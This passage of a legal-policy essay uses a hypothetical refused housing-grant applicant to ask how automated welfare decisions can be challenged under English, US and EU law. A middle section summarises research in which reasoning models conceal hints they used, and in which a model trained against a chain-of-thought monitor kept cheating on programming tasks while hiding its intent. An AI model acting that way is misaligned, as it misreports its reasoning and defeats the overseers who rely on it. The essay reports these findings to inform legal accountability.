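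Fairness doesn't always require officials to give reasons. In the *Institute of Dental Surgery* case, decided soon after *Doody*, judges held that a funding council need not explain why it had given an institute's research a low rating, because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. A hardship grant seems closer to *Doody*, because a refusal can seriously affect someone's life. But a department could argue that choosing among deserving applicants is more like rating research.

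An official who had to give reasons at the time of a decision can't ordinarily expand or change them later. One authority for this rule is *Bancoult* (2007), a case about the exiled people of the Chagos Islands. Courts are especially reluctant to allow changes if no record from the time supports the new version. They have been more flexible when the official gave no reasons at first, and have sometimes accepted an explanation from later letters. Sales thinks this flexibility may suit automated systems, which often can't give reasons immediately without losing speed. He would still have judges examine late reasons carefully, especially if the official responsible for the system can't personally explain the result.

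This gives departments an odd incentive to withhold reasons, because a department may be held to bad reasons it gave but allowed to write better ones later if it gave none.

American law is stricter about late reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the financial regulator refused to let those shares convert into shares of the new company on the same terms as everyone else's. The regulator relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the refusal, and declined to uphold it on grounds the regulator might have given but hadn't. The regulator then reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. A claimant who wins under *Chenery* can therefore get a new decision that rests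 on the regulator's actual reasons, but the outcome may be no better for them.

### The refusal that repeats past decisions

Applicant D has a secure tenancy, but her violent ex-partner knows her address. The hardship grant form has no field for this danger, so she explains it in a letter.

A system trained to repeat past decisions uses only D's form. Officers funded 12% of people with similar forms, so the system refuses her. If D asks why, the only true answer is that officers usually refused people whose forms looked like hers. This doesn't explain why she should be refused under a statute that requires attention to severity of need. The department may be unable to give a better reason, because the files don't record why those officers decided as they did.

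D still has two good arguments. Fairness arguably required the department to give her reasons, and the officer had to consider how severe her need was, which includes the danger. She can use a list of the system's inputs to prove that the danger was not considered, because none of them records it. A court could cancel the refusal and order the department to decide again after someone has read her letter. It would not normally award her the grant, and the money may already have gone to somebody else.

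D would find it much harder to show that the system had learned a prejudice from the officers, for example against foreign surnames. She would need data on other applicants, records of the training and an expert to interpret them. In English judicial review, evidence usually comes in written statements, and the court does not usually order disclosure of documents. It relies instead on the public body's duty of candour, which requires the body to explain the relevant facts fully even when they harm its case. Sales expects challenges to automated decisions to need more, including cross-examination of experts and disclosure of code, sometimes only to a small group bound to confidentiality. All of this could easily cost more than the grant is worth.

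The department could also disclose a good deal about the tool even if it couldn't explain D's score. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), argues that an agency can explain a tool's design, function and use even when nobody can explain how the model turns facts into predictions. *Machine Rulemaking* lists some of what engineers can describe, including the training data, what the model predicts, where it fits in the office's workflow and its error rates in testing. Strandburg thinks such information can serve much of the purpose that explanations have traditionally served when agencies make rules. In D's case, it would show that the developers trained the model on decisions, not on what happened to people, and never gave it any letters.

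Strandburg also argues that with only this information, it is harder to judge whether the tool's criteria will work in unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and people who know the subject to understand each other. In D's case, for example, a caseworker who read the rule "refuse anyone with a secure tenancy" would probably think of domestic violence at once, but might look through 200 input variables and a table of error rates without thinking of it.

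Under *Chenery*, if an American agency refused D because the model gave her a low score, its lawyers couldn't defend the refusal in court by arguing that her need was slight. They would have the awkward task of arguing that what officers usually did was a lawful ground for refusing her.

### The refusal that optimizes housing

Suppose the department uses an optimizer with a published formula, gain plus 0.4 times need. The form shows a secure tenancy, so the system predicts that D will probably keep her home. An expert then looks at older cases in which officers' notes mention violence, finds that many of those people had to flee, and re-estimates her prospects.

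| | Using the form alone | With the danger included |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stable housing without the grant | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| The same chance with the grant | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Gain | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Need | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Score | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Applicant B won the grant with a score of $0.35 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.59$, so D can argue that the department overlooked a fact that would have put her first. If the imitator had made the decision, she could show only that the danger was missing, because nobody knew how officers would have judged it.

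D can also challenge the formula's objective. The formula counts anyone with a stable home after six months as a success, including someone who stays in a dangerous flat because they can't afford to leave. A charity could make this objection without knowing about D or machine learning, and a judge could ask whether this measure serves the purpose of the Act. D is less likely to succeed in court by arguing that need should have a weight above 0.4, because under the *Tesco* rule the department decides how much weight to give each factor.

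If D wins on the missing fact, the court could order the department to score her again. The department has more to lose if she wins on the objective, because the court could declare it unlawful, which would cast doubt on every refusal that relied on it. The department may therefore prefer to settle her case before a judge reaches that argument.

Publishing the formula doesn't make every part of the decision contestable. D can't see why the model estimated her chance of keeping her home at 0.80 rather than 0.60. She could ask how accurate the model's estimates have been for people in danger, but if the form never recorded danger, the department can't tell her.

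### The refusal with a well-written letter

A language model could read the whole application, including D's letter, and write out how it weighed the statutory factors. D would read that the department took the threats seriously, but that she has a secure tenancy and other applicants have nowhere to sleep.

D can at least argue that a secure tenancy is of little use to someone who has to flee, and if the letter had misstated her circumstances, she could point to the mistaken sentence. But the department appears to have considered every factor it had to, and it was free to decide how much weight to give each one. The refusal is therefore probably harder to overturn than a bare score, even though it is easier to understand.

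Her remaining argument is that the letter doesn't give the real grounds. If the model marked her down for her surname and then wrote a lawful justification, a court could cancel the refusal because it rested on an irrelevant consideration. She can't prove this from the letter, because it could read the same whether or not her surname affected the decision.

### Whether models disclose what influenced them

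Researchers have tested the assumption that a model's written reasoning reveals why it gave an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they respond. They worked as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured that answer. Others were improper, such as a message offering the answer from unauthorised access to a system.
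3. Select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A judge could therefore easily be wrong to take a long and careful letter as a sign of candour.

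The researchers also trained a model in settings where it earned a reward for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and a quiz question with a planted hint is very different from a benefits file. The hints were also easy to use without thinking. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that concealment is much harder when a model can't carry out the improper step without working through it in writing. An elaborate plan to keep a family off the housing figures would probably leave traces in the reasoning. But a model can mark down an applicant because of their surname without any written working, so prejudice is one of the influences least likely to appear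 there.

More recent work is partly reassuring. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as thinking through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. This suggests that models would also struggle to clean up their reasoning for a reader. The agents that Prasad and colleagues caught taking shortcuts also tended to write down that they had noticed the problem.

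D should therefore ask for the model's working as well as the letter. The working may contain something that damages the department's case, though finding nothing proves little. Some suppliers give their customers only a summary of the working, and the department then has no full version to hand over.

### What happens when developers train the reasoning

A department that found improper reasoning in its AI's written working might try to remove it through further training. OpenAI researchers tested a version of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and used a weaker model to detect the cheating. The weaker model caught 95% of it when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

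The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the weaker model found an intention to cheat in the reasoning. At first this reduced the cheating somewhat. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to, so the weaker model missed most of the cheating.

This is a serious problem for approval-based training, because if letters that mention surnames get low ratings, the model learns not to mention surnames, whether or not they still affect its choices. One way to reduce the problem is to rate only what officers can check against the file, such as whether a summary of the evidence is accurate, and not score the model's reasoning at all. The department would then have a record of that reasoning that the model had not been trained to make pleasing to readers.

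### Officials rationalise too

The reasons people give for their decisions are not a high standard for AI to meet, because they can leave out what influenced the decision. The federal judges in the simulated war crimes appeal favoured the remorseful defendant without mentioning sympathy. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

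Courts can work with such reasons partly because they can check whether the evidence supports a stated reason, and whether it would justify the decision, without knowing whether it was sincere. *Machine Rulemaking* adds that people who know they may have to explain themselves tend to decide in ways they can defend. If so, the duty to give reasons improves human decisions before anyone challenges them. But Baker and colleagues' experiment suggests that pressure on a model's explanations may improve the explanations without improving its decisions.

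Judges sometimes reject a reason because it isn't the real one. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation that it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights, because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived that reason. The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* describes a similar problem with AI, since the reason a model gives for a decision may not be the one it used. In the census case there were emails and meetings to examine, but a model leaves no such record unless the department keeps one.

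One advantage of a model over an official is that the department can change one fact in a file and run the decision again, whereas an official would remember the file. Suppose a model grants 310 of 1,000 old applications when they carry foreign surnames and 460 when the same applications carry English ones. If none of the decision letters mentioned surnames, they left out a factor that affected the outcome.

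Testing whether the model weighed D's danger is harder. Removing her letter might not change the result, either because the model gave the danger no weight or because it gave it some weight and still rated the other applicants as worse off. The department would have to try many files in which the danger ranged from an unwelcome phone call to a broken-down door. If even the worst of these never changed a result, the sentence about taking threats seriously would be hard to believe. All such tests need the exact version of the model that made the decision, so the department has to keep it or make sure the supplier does.

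### Explanations under European law

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case began with an explanation that didn't match the decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

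Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". According to the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (published by BAILII), the information she received indicated that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means an explanation, in a form the person can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step is enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the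 information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat the request was incompatible with the GDPR.

An optimizer can meet this standard fairly easily. The department could tell D that it scored her at 0.14 because she appeared to have a secure home, and that she needed more than 0.59. A department using an imitator could tell her that a form with no tenancy would have raised the predicted chance of approval from 12% to, say, 60%. That would be true and easy to understand, but it would not be a reason to refuse her. Neither explanation would reveal that the danger was missing from the system's data, because a department can only vary the facts that its system uses. A clear letter from a language model would not necessarily satisfy the Court, since it might not describe the principles actually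 applied.

CK waited years to benefit from the right. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, although the company had given her no further information. The Court of Justice explained what she was entitled to know more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. The right would probably not apply to a department whose officer carefully considers each recommendation.

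Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, covering decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, even if a human makes the final choice. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so D's case would probably qualify. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

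On the most natural reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, so D could use it from that date. A manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, Sozialministerium (2025), gave the same starting date. The amendment that the EU adopted in 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not change that general date. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in the chapter on monitoring and remedies, which the postponement doesn't cover.

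However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems like D's as high-risk apply only from December 2, 2027. A department could argue that nobody can use the right before then. It could also rely on the transitional rules set out in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A high-risk system already in service before the rules begin generally stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Someone whose application goes through an older, unchanged system might therefore have to wait until 2030 to use the right. In the meantime, the GDPR remains the safer basis for a request, though Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

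### One flaw and many refusals

If a form has no field for danger, it probably fails other applicants besides D. Sales notes that English courts have no formal process for examining claims together because they involve the same algorithm, and suggests using test cases or group litigation. He also asks whether a claimant should have to prove that the whole system is flawed, which few could do. If there are signs of a wider problem, he would have courts require the public body to explain how the system works and what results it produces, since it holds the information.

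Time limits make this harder. A claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest. The hardship programme checks people's housing after six months, so D would have to sue before anyone knew how the other people refused help had fared. Sales thinks judges should be more willing to extend the limit in such cases. He would also prefer the duty of candour to begin before a claim starts, because people need to know how a system works to show they have an arguable case.

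Some faults appear only after a system has been in use for a while. *Machine Rulemaking* describes a hypothetical disability-benefits model, trained on officials' past decisions, that starts to delay claims only from people named Daniel, though any one Daniel would see just an ordinary delay. The note proposes annual reports on a model's error rates and strange results, and a right to challenge an agency's decision to keep using it. Americans can already petition an agency to repeal a rule and sue if it refuses, but courts defer heavily to such refusals.

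A successful challenge can also raise the question of what to do about thousands of past decisions. Sales notes that judges have said the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows, but that it is hard to find cases where they ordered something they expected to cause chaos. He suggests orders that do justice to the claimant while giving the public body time to fix a generally effective system. For the hardship grant, a court might allow six months to add a field for danger and review old refusals, but D would need someone to read her letter that week.
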